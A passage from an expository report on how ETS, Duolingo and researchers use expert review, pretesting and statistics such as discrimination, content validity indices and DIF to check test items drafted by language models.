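| Fairness reviewer | Many people know nothing about bankers' bonuses. | Moves the question to a repair shop, whose owner wants to tell new customers how long they may have to wait |
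| Statistician, second reading | A cautious owner would now give the longest wait. | Has the owner describe a typical wait |

The item now reads:

> Five customers at a repair shop waited 4, 5, 5, 6 and 80 minutes. The owner wants to tell new customers how long a typical wait was. Which figure should the owner use?
>
> A. The mean, because it takes every waiting time into account
> B. The median, because one very long wait barely affects it
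> C. The range, because it shows how much the waiting times vary
> D. The longest wait, because no customer waited longer than that

The fairness reviewer was right to change the item's setting, but the new wording made a distractor defensible as a correct answer. If the statistician had approved the item before that edit and not reviewed it again, the flaw would have reached the pretest.

ETS's procedure offers some protection against this. According to Manna and colleagues, several specialists who had no part in writing a question review it one after another. Each can request changes or reject it, and it can be used only if all of them accept it. For multiple-choice questions, their checks include whether the key is the only correct answer and whether the distractors are plausible. Editors also review all material, in addition to the fairness reviews that ETS has long required. Manna and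 colleagues call the specialists' reviews independent but add that each reviewer typically consults the previous one about suggested changes. This probably helps keep reviewers from undoing each other's edits, but a reviewer who has just discussed a question with a colleague may be less likely to challenge its key.

Duolingo reviews items in two phases, according to *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (von Davier, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The first covers quality, including whether the item tests the construct, reads coherently and is factually accurate. The second covers fairness and bias, and at least two people review each item. In the 2022 pilot, 12 outside reviewers and six Duolingo employees reviewed 789 reading passages and their questions. Each passage had at least three content reviews and two fairness reviews, and 454 passages (58%) passed.

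Duolingo also trains its reviewers before they start, then mixes items with known verdicts into their normal work to measure their accuracy and consistency. Reviewers who approve every item may get more training. The company also tracks speed, partly to see whether reviewers become more efficient over time. A reviewer who speeds up may have become more skilled or may be checking less, and the planted items are a good way to tell the difference.

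Records of review can also help with the next batch of drafts. *STAIR-AIG* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a review tool that collects experts' feedback so that developers can refine prompts and models. In a trial of the tool, one human expert and four OpenAI models reviewed generated items for a critical thinking test. The models were consistent but lenient. The expert's ratings were stricter and more varied, and the expert identified problems such as cultural insensitivity and content irrelevant to the construct. With only one expert, the study can't show how far another would have agreed. Since it compared ratings of items, it also doesn't show how much the stored feedback improves later drafts.

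### Pretesting, and items that skip it

Suppose 500 people answer the repair shop question in a pretest. Of these, 57% choose the median, 33% the mean, 8% the range and 2% the longest wait. The item's discrimination is .36. An editor suggests replacing the longest wait, which hardly anyone chose, with the mode. The statistician points out that the mode is 5 minutes, the same as the median, so the item would again have two correct answers. The team could look for another distractor, but the new version would need its own pretest, so the team accepts the item as it is.

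The TOEFL tries out new questions by mixing them, unscored, into the first part of a section, with up to 15 in reading and 12 in listening alongside 35 scored questions in each. Duolingo's 2022 pilot put its questions at the end of the practice test, where nearly 200,000 sessions produced an average of 425 responses to each of 5,246 items. Attali and colleagues counted each blank a test taker had to fill as an item. Average discrimination was .27, and 6% of the items were below .10. About 3% of the distractors were chosen by people with a higher average total score than those who chose the key. Some of these results may be due to chance, but others may reflect wrong keys or second correct answers that at least three content reviewers had missed. Removing those distractors reduced the share of items below .10 to 2%.

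Duolingo no longer requires a separate pretest for two types of vocabulary item, one in which test takers decide whether a word is real and one in which they complete a partly deleted word in a sentence. *S2A3* (Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts a new item's difficulty and discrimination from features such as how common the word is. The item then goes straight into the live test, where it counts towards scores at a reduced weight until enough people have answered it. Duolingo's *What if new test items didn't need to wait* reports that the company has added tens of thousands of vocabulary items this way, starting with a single item type.

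The reduced weight comes from averaging over what the system doesn't yet know. Suppose that strong learners answer a well-studied item correctly 88% of the time and weak learners 12%. A correct answer is then about seven times as likely from a strong learner as from a weak one (88/12), so it says a lot about ability. Now take a new item that is equally likely to be very easy or very hard:

| | Strong learners correct | Weak learners correct |
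|---|---|---|
| If the item is very easy | about 100% | 88% |
| If the item is very hard | 12% | about 0% |
| **Average** | **56%** | **44%** |

A correct answer is now only about 1.3 times as likely from a strong learner as from a weak one (56/44), so it barely changes the estimate of someone's ability.

Sharpnack and colleagues tested the system on 100,000 simulated sessions. Estimated and true abilities correlated at .83 to .90, and a version that treated its estimates of each item as certain did about equally well. But they drew the simulated items' true properties from their own statistical model, so the simulation can't show what happens when an item has a fault that the model doesn't represent, such as a sentence that two different words complete equally well. Real responses would probably reveal such a fault in time, and the reduced weight limits the damage until then. Still, by the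 time an expert sees the statistics for one of these items, it has already affected people's scores.

### Test forms and live items

The two tests also differ in how easily experts can review a complete set of questions. TOEFL reading and listening each have two stages, and a test taker's results in the first determine whether the second is easier or harder. ETS assembles the block of questions for each stage in advance, so its specialists can read a whole block before anyone takes it. In the adaptive part of Duolingo's test, an algorithm chooses one question at a time, and there are far too many possible combinations for anyone to read.

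Duolingo's experts have to work on the selection rules instead. Before each significant change to the item bank, the company simulates tests to predict how often each item will appear and how precise the scores will be. The simulations are good for finding items that the algorithm would overuse, but they won't reveal that one passage gives away the answer to a question about another unless someone has thought to code a check for it.

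Once items are live, experts have to decide when to replace them. One of Duolingo's measures, effective bank size, is the number of items of a given type divided by the number in each test. A bank of 720 items with 18 per test has an effective size of 40, enough for 40 tests without repeating an item. But adaptive tests use some items much more than others, so von Davier and colleagues multiply this figure by a measure of how evenly the algorithm uses the bank, which runs from 0 to 1. With a value of .25, the effective size falls from 40 to 10. Their guideline for high-stakes tests is an effective bank size of at least 20, so relying on the first figure alone could make someone too confident about security.

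The company's quality framework also covers changes in difficulty and response time, because an item may have leaked if people start answering it unusually fast. According to Duolingo's (2024) slides for English-language teachers, items get a second fairness review after statistical checks of live results for bias.

Von Davier and colleagues say that experts remain responsible for retiring items. In the system Sharpnack and colleagues describe, however, the algorithm gradually stops selecting items that discriminate poorly, so no one needs to retire them. This protects scores, but an item can drop out of use without anyone asking what was wrong with it. If a bad prompt caused the fault, the next batch may have it too.

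### What ETS and Duolingo document

Both companies document their procedures better than their results. ETS's manual lists who reviews TOEFL questions, in what order and against which criteria. It is much vaguer about AI. For "some task types", specialists use "proprietary technological capabilities" to generate content, which then goes through the normal review. In *Trust as a Product Feature*, Jackson (2026), who heads AI products at ETS, writes more directly that close to 80% of the organisation's assessment content now starts as an AI draft. Jackson doesn't break the figure down by test.

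ETS's *Using AI to Craft Even Better Assessments* (2024) promises "human-expert checks and balances every step of the way" for TOEFL material. It lists nine steps, from defining the skills to a final review of the assembled form. The list omits pretesting, although the manual shows that the TOEFL has unscored questions. None of these three documents gives the share of AI drafts that reviewers reject or edit, or says how often reviewers miss a fault. ETS may well have such figures, but outsiders can't check the quality of its review without seeing them.

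Duolingo has published more, including the 58% survival rate and the statistics from the 2022 pilot, but these results come from GPT-3 drafts and are weak evidence about the current models or reviewers. Von Davier and colleagues list what the company measures now, including how many items reviewers reject, which parts they edit and how well they agree. The only figures they report for these measures are in a graph of edits to reading passages generated in 2023. Duolingo's monitoring dashboard doesn't yet include reviewer consistency or edits to each part of an item, which staff analyse separately.

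The most useful figure could be the share of planted faults that Duolingo's reviewers catch. A low rejection rate alone could mean excellent drafts or careless reviewers, and outsiders could begin to tell which if Duolingo published that share.

Duolingo's documents also differ on some details. The manual says that items with fairness problems are edited if possible, whereas von Davier and colleagues say such items are discarded. The practice may have changed between 2025 and 2026. For larger changes, such as a new item type, Burstein and colleagues describe a formal record called an Exam Change Proposal. It sets out the evidence for the change, and several experts have to approve it before launch.

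### A 12-item test for social work interns

*Expanding the Team* (2025) describes a much smaller project, a test for social work students on placements in American schools, and gives a fuller account of what reviewers find. Unusually, psychometricians produced the drafts. The social work experts had neither the time nor the training to write a test, and the psychometricians didn't know social work.

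The two groups first agreed on 12 learning objectives, with one item for each. Two psychometricians then drafted the items with ChatGPT, using the GPT-4 model released in March 2023. They used follow-up prompts to fix faults they could recognise without knowing the subject. For example, they told the model to remove negatives, shorten stems that taught the answer, and make sure the correct option wasn't the longest. One of the programme's leaders then checked the content, including whether each item had only one correct answer, and the team made minor changes.

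Next, five social work experts reviewed the items separately and discussed them in two online meetings. They left three items as they were and changed the other nine, or 75%:

| Decision | Items |
|---|---|
| No change | 3 |
| Change the answer options | 5 |
| Change the stem and the options | 3 |
| Delete the item | 1 |

In their separate reviews, the experts had raised enough doubts about five of the 12 items that the researchers suggested revising the answer options, since more than one might be correct. Two psychometricians and a content expert who was checking for this problem had already approved those items. The study had no human-written items, so it can't show that ChatGPT's drafts were worse than a person's, but it does suggest that one content reviewer may not be enough. Because each objective had only one item, the team would have to write a replacement for the deleted item or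 leave its objective untested.

### The item content validity index

Test developers often reduce a panel's judgements of relevance to a single number for each item, the item content validity index:

index = experts who rate the item relevant / all experts on the panel

If all five members of a panel consider an item relevant, the index is 5/5 = 1.00. With one dissenter it is 4/5 = .80, and with two it is 3/5 = .60. A panel this small gives a coarse measure, since each person moves the result by .20. It can also produce a high value by chance. If all five decided by coin toss, at least four would call the item relevant about 19% of the time.

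*Expanding the Team* doesn't calculate the index, but its five experts answered yes or no to whether each item matched its learning objective, which comes close to rating relevance. Their answers give an index of 1.00 for ten items, .80 for one and .40 for another. The average of .93 looks excellent, yet nine of the 12 items needed changes.

An item can be perfectly relevant and still be faulty. All five experts agreed that item 6 matched its objective, for an index of 1.00, but three of them doubted that it had a single correct answer. Similarly, everyone on a panel could have called the second draft of the bonus question relevant, even though it had two correct answers. A high content validity index shows that items belong in the test, but the test maker needs separate evidence that the answer keys are right.

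### How much expert time is saved

In the social work project, drafting an item took about five minutes, including follow-up prompts and the psychometricians' checks. *Expanding the Team* compares this with the average of 31.5 minutes a trained human writer took in another study. At these rates, 12 items would take one hour instead of 6.3. The paper advises caution because nobody timed the two methods under the same conditions.

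It also doesn't report how long the panel took, which is probably the larger amount of time. If the two meetings lasted an hour each, the five experts spent ten hours in them, on top of their separate reviews. Human-written items would need a panel as well, so the 5.3 hours saved on drafting could still be a real saving. But if extra faults in the AI drafts required one more hour-long meeting, the panel would spend another five hours, nearly all of the time saved.

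Duolingo's 2022 pilot is one of the few projects with an estimate of how long review took. Attali and colleagues put it at about 15 minutes per passage, including the questions, across all rounds. If that applies to all 789 passages, review took about 197 hours in total, or 26 minutes for each of the 454 passages that remained at the end. Each of those had 11 or 12 items, so review took a little over two minutes per usable item. These figures exclude the time spent developing the prompts and filters, which a company can spread over many later batches.

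Two minutes per item is very little time. Each passage had at least five reviews, so the average review lasted three minutes or less, and in that time a content reviewer had to read a passage of 100 to 175 words and check every option. The pilot had no comparison group with slower review, so it can't show whether more time would have caught the distractors that later attracted the stronger test takers. To measure the time saved, a team would have to produce items both ways, time everyone involved until the items passed a pretest, and divide each total by the number of items that survived.

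## The validity argument for expert oversight

A test maker could let a language model draft its items, pretest them all and keep those with good statistics, without asking an expert to read any. The main argument against doing this concerns validity and has four premises:

1. Any interpretation of test scores needs evidence that the items represent the construct.
2. A model's draft, and the answer key that comes with it, are not evidence of this.
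3. Expert judgement supplies part of the evidence.
4. Response statistics cannot replace the part that experts supply.

If all four are true, a test maker that drafts items with a model still needs experts to judge the content. The experts don't have to read every item if they have checked the template that produced it.

### Gaps that statistics don't show

How much evidence about content a test needs depends on what the scores are for. An employer who only wants to predict sales could defend a personality test by showing that high scorers sell more, whatever its items are about. A nursing board can't argue that way, because the public takes a licence to mean that its holder knows how to give drugs safely. The exam therefore has to cover giving drugs.

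Two sets of items can have similar statistics and still measure different things. In *Comparison of AI and Human-Generated Item Performance*, Belwalkar, Curnow and Campbell (2025) of the American Institutes for Research (AIR) compared personality items written by ChatGPT-4 with human-written ones for learning agility, proactivity and self-regulation. The model wrote 45 items for each trait. The 40 to 43 human items per trait had an advantage because they came from published scales that earlier research had validated. After 686 people rated their agreement with the statements, the researchers cut each set to a short final scale.

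Reliability, here meaning how consistently a scale's items rank people, was .83, .87 and .92 for the three AI scales and .88, .92 and .89 for their human counterparts. Longer scales tend to be more reliable, and the longer scale in each pair was. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates a scale's reliability at a different length. With as many items as the human scales, the AI scales would reach about .86, .90 and .91, so the two sets are almost equally reliable at the same length.

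Their content differed much more. For each trait, the two sets shared at least one dimension, but more dimensions appeared in only one of them. In a companion paper, *Using Generative AI for Item Development*, Cheban-Gore, Belwalkar and Curnow warn of "construct underrepresentation", where a test leaves out part of what it should measure. A reliability of .90 has no bearing on whether a scale with nothing on handling stress still measures self-regulation, so someone has to decide that.

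The similar reliabilities also come from selected items. Four researchers reviewed the AI items and judged that about 20% had nothing to do with the intended trait. At least some of those items seem to have reached the participants, because the survey could not otherwise have had more than 250 items. But the final AI scales kept only 31 of the 135 draft items.

A calculation shows how little response data may reveal about missing content. Suppose a test plan gives equal weight to calculating percentages and reading graphs, and people's abilities in the two skills correlate at r = .80. If a model drafts only percentage items, ability in that one skill still correlates with ability across the whole plan at

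√((1 + r) / 2) = √.90 = .95

Every item could discriminate well, and the ranking of test takers would hardly change. That may be enough to sort a large group, but it doesn't justify telling an employer that a particular person can read a graph.

### The model's own answer key

In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write items in Polish for fourth-grade TIMSS, an international assessment of mathematics and science. One draft item asked for the largest number that can be added to 84 to give a result still divisible by 4. There is no such number, because adding any multiple of 4 works. When the researchers gave the item back to GPT-4o, it answered 4, though its explanation included 8, 12 and 16 as numbers that would also work. It also rated the item as suitable for fifth or sixth grade.

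A model that relies on an outdated guideline when it writes an item will probably rely on it again when it checks the answer, so asking it to solve its own item again can miss a wrong key. This check would catch most wrong keys if the model's mistakes were unrelated from one attempt to the next. An independent calculation is better evidence that the key is correct. Software can confirm that the coat in the first example costs £54, but not that a question about discounts belongs in the test.

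Human writers' drafts need checking too. *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 items by GPT-4o with 100 by a team of 26 subject-matter experts, all for an emergency medicine exam in Hong Kong. Six reviewers found that 11 AI items and one human item had either no correct answer or more than one. More of the human items had ambiguous stems (15 against 3) and mistakes in grammar or spelling (24 against none). The reviewers knew which items came from the model, which may have influenced these counts. Still, the AI items read better but more often had faulty keys, so fluency was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

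### AI-drafted items that perform like human ones

AI-drafted items often perform about as well as human-written ones when people answer them. Whether this suggests that expert judgement adds little depends on what experts had done to the items beforehand.

Expert reviewers did a good deal of work on the AI items in the Hong Kong study. The researchers pasted the reviewers' comments into ChatGPT, which revised its items, and the reviewers then met again to approve them. Review took 15 person-hours for the AI items and 17 for the human ones, so nearly all the time saved was in writing, which took two hours for the AI items and 71 for the human ones. Twenty-four doctors took the AI items as a mock exam three weeks before they sat the real exam with the human items.

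In *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions*, Linde, Fichter and colleagues (2026) selected from GPT-4o's drafts but barely edited them. Specialists in Cologne wrote 24 items on radiology, nuclear medicine and radiation oncology. For each one, the researchers had GPT-4o draft two items from the same learning objective and used the second if the first was unsatisfactory. For two topics both drafts were unsuitable, so they prompted the model again. Their only edit to the chosen drafts was to delete one filler word. Then 82 medical students and 46 physicians took all 48 items without knowing which ones GPT-4o had written, and their guesses about the source of each item were no better than chance.

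*AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions* (Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) describes the heaviest filtering, in a Swiss specialist exam in gynaecology and obstetrics. GPT-4o produced 90 drafts. An initial screening removed half, most often because they were too simple or had structural flaws such as implausible distractors. A review board that didn't know where the items came from approved 23 of the remaining 45. The exam committee allowed only 12 of those into the exam, favouring the best, so 13% of the drafts reached candidates. Experts wrote 25 new items in a workshop, of which the board approved 15 and the exam used 14.

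In the largest study, *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025), no expert screened the draft questions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote them from the syllabus, homework and past exams of individual American college courses. The same model then discarded the questions it rated as bad and picked the ten hardest of the rest for each exam. In 71 classes, 1,208 students took these exams, and in 20 statistics classes, 478 students took questions from a 2012 practice exam for AP Statistics, a standardised course for American high schools.

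| Study | Test takers | Items, AI / human | Expert filtering of AI drafts | Correct answers, AI / human | Discrimination, AI / human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and colleagues | 24 | 100 / 100 | Revision until a panel approved | 78% / 69% | .22 / .26 |
| Linde and colleagues | 128 | 24 / 24 | Choice between drafts | 67% / 65% | .29 / .27 |
| Anschuetz and colleagues | 304 | 12 / 14 | 90 drafts cut to 12 | 85% / 74% | No significant difference |
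| Isley and colleagues | 1,686 | 10 per course / 24 | None | 60% / 39% | 1.3 / 1.2 |

The discrimination figures are comparable only within a row. Law and colleagues subtract the success rate of the bottom 27% of candidates from that of the top 27%, Linde and colleagues use a correlation, and Isley and colleagues use a statistical model's parameter, for which values around 1 are moderate.

None of the four studies found that the AI items discriminated significantly worse than the human items. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) reports the same result, and its AI items were again significantly easier than the human ones. In the three medical studies, however, experts had repaired or removed weak drafts before anyone measured discrimination. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 drafts are good, with a discrimination of .30, and 60 are weak, with a discrimination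 of .05. The average is .15. If experts keep all the good drafts and remove three-quarters of the weak ones, 55 remain, with an average of .23. Compared with human items at .25, the AI items would look poor before review and about equal after it. Similar discrimination after review reflects the work of both the model and its reviewers, and is what one would expect if the review worked.

The three medical studies are weaker evidence for review than they may look, because none of them tried the rejected drafts on test takers. Some of those drafts might have performed well. To find out, a test maker would have to pretest the rejected items along with the approved ones.

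Small samples also make it easy to find no difference between AI and expert items. With 24 doctors, the top and bottom 27% are six or seven people each, so one person's answer can change an item's discrimination index by about .15. The Cologne study had 24 items of each kind, and its results are consistent with the AI items being anywhere from roughly .05 worse to .09 better on average. Two sets of items can also perform equally because both are poor. In *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* (2026), 15 AI items and 14 expert items had average discrimination indices of .08 and .09, both of which are low.

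The study by Isley and colleagues is a more serious challenge, since a model did all the screening. But they didn't assign the exams at random, and they compared AI items from many subjects with human-written AP items from statistics only. Their statistical model assumes that every item discriminates positively, so an item with the wrong answer key could get a low value but never a negative one. It also pulls each estimate towards the average, more strongly when fewer people have answered the item. Classes that took an AI exam averaged about 17 students, whereas about 200 students answered each AP item. This may partly explain why none of the AI items fell in the study's "low" band while 8% of the AP items did.

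Even with these weaknesses, the study is good evidence that a model can do some of the screening that experts do elsewhere. It doesn't show that experts are unnecessary for content, because the lecturers' syllabuses and past exams had already defined what each course covered, and the study has no independent check of whether ten questions represented a course fairly.

### Drafts that experts had barely filtered

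AI items tend to do worse with less filtering. Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli (2026), in *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, had Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4, write 120 paediatrics items. An examiner chose 25 for accuracy and coverage rather than quality, and a consultant confirmed the keys. Among 159 students, the AI items had an average discrimination of .19, against .29 for 25 items that a consultant had written without peer review. Three AI items had negative discrimination, but none of the human-written ones did. The prompts were only a sentence long, so better ones might have narrowed the gap. But an expert had approved the keys of all three items with negative discrimination, which suggests that confirming the key is not enough to ensure that an item discriminates well.

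The TIMSS study is the most detailed test of nearly raw drafts. In its first stage, a panel of five experienced teachers for each subject rated 80 drafts and 20 real TIMSS items. The researchers had removed duplicates and corrected obvious slips but had not otherwise improved the drafts. The teachers preferred the real items, though by less than one might expect. In mathematics, they judged the real items "ready to use" in 66% of verdicts, compared with 46 to 63% for the drafts, depending on how many sample items the prompt contained. In science, the figures were 58% and 39 to 51%. TIMSS is one of the world's most carefully developed tests, yet in both subjects about a third or more of the verdicts on its items were that they were not ready to use.

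In the second stage, 1,201 Polish fourth-graders answered 96 AI-generated items mixed with 96 from TIMSS. This time the researchers excluded drafts with false statements, repeated options or no correct answer. The table shows how many items had each problem.

| Problem | Maths, TIMSS (47 items) | Maths, AI (48) | Science, TIMSS (48) | Science, AI (48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far too easy or too hard | 2 | 14 | 3 | 18 |
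| Negative discrimination | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Low positive discrimination | 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| A distractor that hardly anyone chose | 14 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| At least one problem of any kind | 18 | 23 | 19 | 32 |

The main weakness of the AI items was their difficulty. Many multiple-choice mathematics items were too easy, and more than half of the science items that required a written answer were too hard. The distractors in the AI items were no worse than those in TIMSS. The comparison puts the AI items at a disadvantage, because the TIMSS items had already been through years of review and field trials, and first drafts by human writers would have had problems too. It still shows how much work remains after a model like GPT-4o drafts the items.

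Muszyński and colleagues estimated the correlation between the ability measured by the TIMSS items and the ability measured by the AI items at .88 in mathematics and .90 in science, and concluded that both sets measure essentially the same construct. That conclusion is reasonable for ranking pupils. But correlations like these can't show that the AI items covered the TIMSS framework, because in the percentage example a test that omitted half its plan reached .95. The AI drafts were in fact repetitive. Several were about electrical conductivity, and two required the area of a rectangle measuring 8 cm by 5 cm.

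### What experts agree on and what they can't predict

When experts disagree, it may be unclear what their judgement is evidence of. In the Cologne study, four experts rated how appropriate and how instructive each item was. Their agreement was .18 for appropriateness and .07 for instructiveness, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The TIMSS panel is more useful because it separates the questions experts were asked. The figures below show chance-corrected agreement (Gwet's AC), where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

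| Question for the teachers | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Which content area does the item belong to? | .97 | .97 |
| Does it have exactly one correct answer? | .90 | .71 |
| Is its difficulty suitable? | .68 | .54 |
| Is it ready to use? | .38 | .20 |
| Does it require knowledge, application or reasoning? | .49 | .03 |

The teachers agreed most on what an item is about and whether its key is right, which are the judgments that matter most to the validity argument. They agreed least on overall quality and on the kind of thinking an item requires, where the science teachers' agreement was no better than chance. None of them had worked on TIMSS, and they had no joint training session, so practice with the categories would probably have helped. Their agreement also doesn't prove that they were right. In science, a fifth of their judgments on real TIMSS items were that the item did not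 have exactly one correct answer, and some of those judgments may have been wrong.

Experts' estimates of difficulty, by contrast, can be compared with results, and in earlier studies they ranged from nearly useless to fairly accurate. In the Swiss exam, experts rejected drafts most often for low complexity, and the review board then judged the complexity of the remaining items without knowing who had written them. Despite these two checks for items that were too easy, candidates answered 85% of the surviving AI items correctly, compared with 74% of the new expert items.

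The TIMSS study included a direct test of expert selection. A third of its AI items were drafts that teachers had rated highly, partly for suitable difficulty. In mathematics, ten of these 16 items had problems, compared with 13 of the 32 that the researchers had taken without expert ratings. In science the selection seemed to help, with problems in eight of the 16 highly rated items and 24 of the 32 others. But only two of the highly rated science items required a written answer, the format in which drafts were most often too hard, compared with 14 of the others. Among multiple-choice science items alone, seven of the 14 highly rated items had problems, compared with 13 of the 18 others. Muszyński and colleagues conclude from the science results that experts can judge difficulty validly, but these results are not enough to support that conclusion.

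These findings limit what experts can contribute, but they do not refute the argument. Expert judgement is good evidence about content and fairly good evidence about keys, but evidence about difficulty has to come from test takers. AIR plans to study whether AI-generated responses resemble real students' responses closely enough to replace them in early trials. If they do, test makers could estimate difficulty roughly and more cheaply, but they would still need someone to decide what the test should cover.

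### When the model knows more than the reviewer

Every comparison in this section used a model that has since been superseded. The AIR and paediatrics studies used GPT-4, the Swiss, Hong Kong, Cologne and TIMSS studies GPT-4o, and the American college study o3-mini. One GPT-4o draft asked for the sum of 123 and 456 and listed the correct answer, 579, twice. Current models will rarely make that mistake, and on many topics their output probably draws on more knowledge than the reviewer has. If the case for expert review rested on catching factual errors, it would weaken with each new model.

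A study of pathology questions suggests how much of it does. Ould Ismail, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology*, had specialists at an American hospital review 260 items by GPT-4 for weekly teaching sessions. They kept 108 unchanged, edited 86 and discarded 66. The reasons for discarding them were:

| Main reason | Items discarded |
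|---|---|
| Too easy, too hard or too obscure for the trainees | 28 |
| Wrong focus for the course, or repetition | 21 |
| Technical faults, such as no correct answer | 14 |
| Other | 3 |

A model with perfect knowledge of pathology might have avoided the 14 technical faults, but not necessarily the 49 items that were unsuitable for these trainees or this course. The table probably understates factual errors because reviewers could correct a wrong key and keep the item. One reviewer commented that the answer to an edited question was initially "totally incorrect". Most items had only one specialist reviewer, so a different specialist might have discarded different items.

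Three kinds of expert contribution remain valuable as models improve. One is deciding the test's purpose. How much a newly qualified nurse must know about drug therapies is a decision about acceptable risk, and a professional body is accountable for it. Experts can use a model to draft a standard, but greater accuracy in pharmacology doesn't give the model the authority to set one.

Experts also know the people who will take the test. The Polish teachers objected to the word "ecosystem" in a fourth-grade item because the curriculum introduces it in grade 8. The science was correct, and an excellent biologist could have missed the problem as easily as a model.

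The third is knowledge of local practice, which may not be written down. Pathologists rejected or changed items that didn't match how their laboratory worked, and the Swiss review board had to settle cases in which hospitals treat the same condition differently. Some of this knowledge could go into a prompt. A model given the Polish curriculum could check every word against it, probably more thoroughly than a teacher. But an expert has to supply the information and keep it current, and confidentiality can limit what goes into the prompt. Anschuetz and colleagues gave GPT-4o no details of their exam's content plan because the exam's content is secret and they were concerned about data security.

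Experts now add little by correcting grammar, enforcing style rules or redoing arithmetic, and their advantage in checking well-documented facts is shrinking. It is harder to say how much they still add by finding a second correct answer. That task takes subject knowledge, which models increasingly have, but in medicine and law it also depends on what competent practitioners would accept. The Guillain-Barré item works because experts agree that the key is the most likely diagnosis. If a model argued for another option and persuaded half the panel, the item would be unfit for use even if the original key was right.

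When a strong model and a reviewer disagree about an item's answer key, the panel shouldn't automatically accept the reviewer's answer. In arithmetic, the model may be right, and a calculation will settle it. In medicine, the reviewer may be relying on a guideline that has changed, or the model may be applying one that doesn't hold in the country where the exam is given. Either way, the panel has a reason to look at the evidence again before anyone sits the exam.

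## The fairness argument for expert oversight

Test makers also defend expert review as a way to keep tests fair. The Center for Assessment, an American non-profit, lists bias among the problems of using generative AI to write test content and calls for rigorous review by human experts (NCIEA, 2026). The usual argument is that language models reproduce biases in their training text and that experts can recognise those biases in a draft, so expert review reduces them. Whether this works depends on what "bias" means, because people use the word in at least three ways.

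### Three things called bias

Reviewers check whether a question offends people and whether it gives some people an advantage. Either problem can occur without the other. *Identifying Fairness Issues in Automatically Generated Testing Content* (Stowe, Longwill, et al., 2024) describes how ETS's content specialists classified both problems in AI drafts for an English test.

One category covers content likely to stir strong emotions. In one example, someone asks about Luis, who is in hospital, and the reply mentions a bad case of Covid-19. A test taker who has lost a relative to the disease may stop concentrating, and the score will partly reflect how well that person copes with distress. The other covers knowledge, skills or experience that the test isn't meant to measure. For example, test takers must decide whether "Yes–I love Taylor Swift!" is a sensible reply to a question about going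 to an Eras Tour show. Someone with excellent English who has never heard of the tour could get this wrong. The revised version asks about "the music concert", and the reply says it was a great performance.

The third kind of bias is differential item functioning (DIF), in which equally able people from different groups perform differently on an item. Psychometricians look for it after a pretest. A reviewer may suspect DIF, but confirming it requires test takers' responses.

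| Problem | Example | How test makers find it |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive, upsetting or stereotyped content | A reply about a serious case of Covid-19 | Reading the item |
| Content that rewards unrelated background knowledge | A question that assumes knowledge of a pop star's tour | Reading the item, and noticing what it takes for granted |
| DIF | An item that women answer correctly less often than men of equal ability | Analysing responses |

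Reviewers looking for unrelated background knowledge have to notice things they know but rarely think about, so written guidelines help. Burstein and colleagues say that Duolingo expanded a published set of fairness guidelines for its own reviewers and updates the expanded version through regular discussions.

Stowe and colleagues had specialists label 601 texts that GPT-4 had written and reviewers had already rejected for various reasons. The specialists found fairness problems in 118 of them, about 20%. Of these, 57 relied on outside knowledge and 74 had emotional content, so 13 had both. The sample excluded texts that reviewers had accepted, so these figures don't give the rate for all drafts, but they do show that experts can find this kind of content in a model's output. Stowe and colleagues add that the safeguards built into models target better-known biases, such as racial stereotypes,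 and would be less likely to stop a question about a concert tour.

Test makers have good reason to remove some offensive content even if it doesn't affect scores, because candidates can't walk away from an exam passage that demeans them. A test maker doesn't need a statistical analysis to decide that nobody should have to read such a passage.

### Why a gap in average scores is not DIF

Groups can have different average scores because they differ in the ability the test measures. Duolingo (2025) points out that some groups of test takers know more English than others, often because their first language resembles English or they studied English longer at school. Psychometricians call this kind of true difference "impact", and the gap between two groups' average scores combines impact and bias. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on DIF, likewise warns that total scores can differ significantly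 between groups even when no item is biased.

Suppose strong readers answer an item correctly 80% of the time and weak readers 40% of the time, whichever group they belong to. Three-quarters of the test takers in group A are strong readers, compared with a quarter in group B. Group A will average 70% on this item and group B 50%, a gap of 20 points. The item still has no DIF, because equally strong readers from the two groups do equally well. The reason group B has fewer strong readers may be unjust, for example if its schools have less money, but rewriting the item would not change that.

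To test for DIF, psychometricians therefore compare people of equal ability. One common method is logistic regression, which fits this equation to the responses to an item:

log-odds of a correct answer = b0 + b1(ability) + b2(group) + b3(ability × group)

The odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A 60% chance gives odds of 1.5 and log-odds of about 0.4. Ability is usually the total test score, rescaled here so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. Group is 0 for test takers in one group and 1 for those in the other.

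The coefficient b2 is the gap in log-odds between the groups at average ability. If b3 is zero and b2 isn't, the gap is the same at every level of ability, which is called uniform DIF. If b3 isn't zero, the gap grows, shrinks or reverses as ability rises, which is called non-uniform DIF. If both are zero, the item has no DIF, however much the groups' averages differ.

Cricket makes a convenient example. Duolingo observes that Indian test takers may have more to say about a picture of a cricket match than some Europeans whose English is just as good. Now imagine a reading question about a cricket report, with b0 = 0.4, b1 = 1 and b2 = −0.8, where group 1 did not grow up with the game. At average ability, the log-odds are 0.4 for group 0 and 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 for group 1, which means chances of 60% and 40%. Perhaps very good readers can work out the unfamiliar terms from context. In that case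 b3 might be 0.3, and the gap would close at the top:

| Ability | Group 0 | Group 1 if b3 = 0 | Group 1 if b3 = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 35% | 20% | 15% |
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 71% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% | 90% |

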